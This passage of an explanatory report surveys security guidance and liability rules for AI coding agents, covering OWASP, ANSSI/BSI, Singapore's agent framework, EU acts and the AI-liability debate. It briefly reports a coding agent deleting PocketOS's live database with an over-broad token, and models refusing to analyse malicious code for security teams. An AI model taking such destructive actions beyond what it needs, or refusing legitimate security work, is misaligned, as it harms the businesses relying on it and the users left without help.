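| NIST's framework and its AI supplement | Secure development of software and models | Suppliers whose contracts require it |
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Attention to security in the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems | Nobody |
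| *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), from the French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI | A risk analysis before adoption, checks on generated code, and more quality control as output grows | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents (2026) | Limits on an agent's tools and data, and a person's approval at important points | Nobody |
| OWASP's lists of the ten main risks, for language model applications and for agents | Protection against each listed risk | Nobody, unless a contract refers to them |

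The French and German paper is the most useful for teams that use AI to write ordinary software. It warns that coding assistants cannot replace experienced developers, and that developers may trust the output too much. Its advice to expand quality control is sensible but expensive. Haynes estimated that reviewing an agent's code can cost far more than generating it, and a company that adopted an agent to save money may not want to spend the savings on reviewers.

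The British guidelines are for companies that build AI systems, and agencies from many other countries endorsed them. The UK government added a voluntary code of practice for all software suppliers in 2025. Under the code, suppliers should develop software securely and fix vulnerabilities promptly, as the EU's act requires, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the code.

OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list for language model applications. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers systems with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database is a clear example of this. OWASP includes invented packages and insecure generated code under "misinformation". Its December 2025 list for agents adds risks such as tool misuse and errors that spread from one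 agent to another.

Singapore's framework recommends that organisations decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones. It also warns that people may come to approve requests too readily, which is consistent with the evidence on approval fatigue.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. If a customer sues a company for negligence, the judge may ask what a careful company would have done, and widely known advice helps to answer that. Giving an agent unlimited access to a live database is harder to defend when several governments have advised against it.

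### Sectors with their own rules

In some industries, the rules for software depend on what it does. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test their systems, report major incidents and manage the risks from technology suppliers. A bank stays responsible for these duties even if another company runs the software. If a contractor's coding agent takes down a bank's payment system, the bank still has to answer to its regulator.

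The law also lets European regulators directly supervise the most important technology suppliers, so they can examine a weakness that could affect hundreds of banks at once. This supervision doesn't make a supplier liable for every error.

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules. Since 2023, the United States has required makers of connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The same AI-written function could therefore go into a photo app with no outside check, but be reviewed by a regulator before sale if it is part of an insulin pump.

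### Who should be responsible

In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether AI companies should be liable for harm their models cause. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules, while the centre-right opposes more regulation.

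The main argument for leaving responsibility with the organisation that uses a model is that it decides what the model can access, who reviews the model's work and when to release that work. The maker of a coding model cannot know whether a script will be used in a game or a bank. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the situation mattered far more than the choice of model. Makers might also restrict their models heavily if they had to pay for every misuse, and security teams have already had trouble with models that refuse to analyse malicious code.

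However, a model's maker can fix some problems for everybody at once. For example, Wu, Ge and colleagues got much more secure code from three of four models by adding one sentence asking for secure code. The maker could put such a sentence in the model's standing instructions, which would protect developers who don't know to ask. Makers can also see failures across thousands of customers, which no single customer can do. And a small app company may go bankrupt before compensating the people it harmed.

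Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The revised Product Liability Directive already applies much of that principle to AI systems, so the comparison is a weak argument for a new law. She also wants rules on testing and development, which would go further. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the act relies mainly on duties and fines and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation from AI companies.

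The withdrawn directive would have helped victims, including businesses, obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault had caused the harm. It would not have made AI companies pay for harm when they were not at fault. Bringing it back would fill part of the gap for businesses but would not give them the protection consumers now have.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a narrower liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. The scheme would not cover most errors in ordinary programming.

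It would be reasonable to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Model makers would answer for unsafe default settings and known failures they didn't disclose, while users would answer for permissions, testing and release. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament who supports new liability rules, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility along a chain of makers and users.

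Liability for the PocketOS deletion is hard to assign because Anthropic's model, Cursor's program, Railway's broad token and PocketOS's storage of that token all contributed to it. If all four companies shared liability, the car rental firms could claim from any of them without first working out whose mistake mattered most. The four companies would then have to settle that among themselves.
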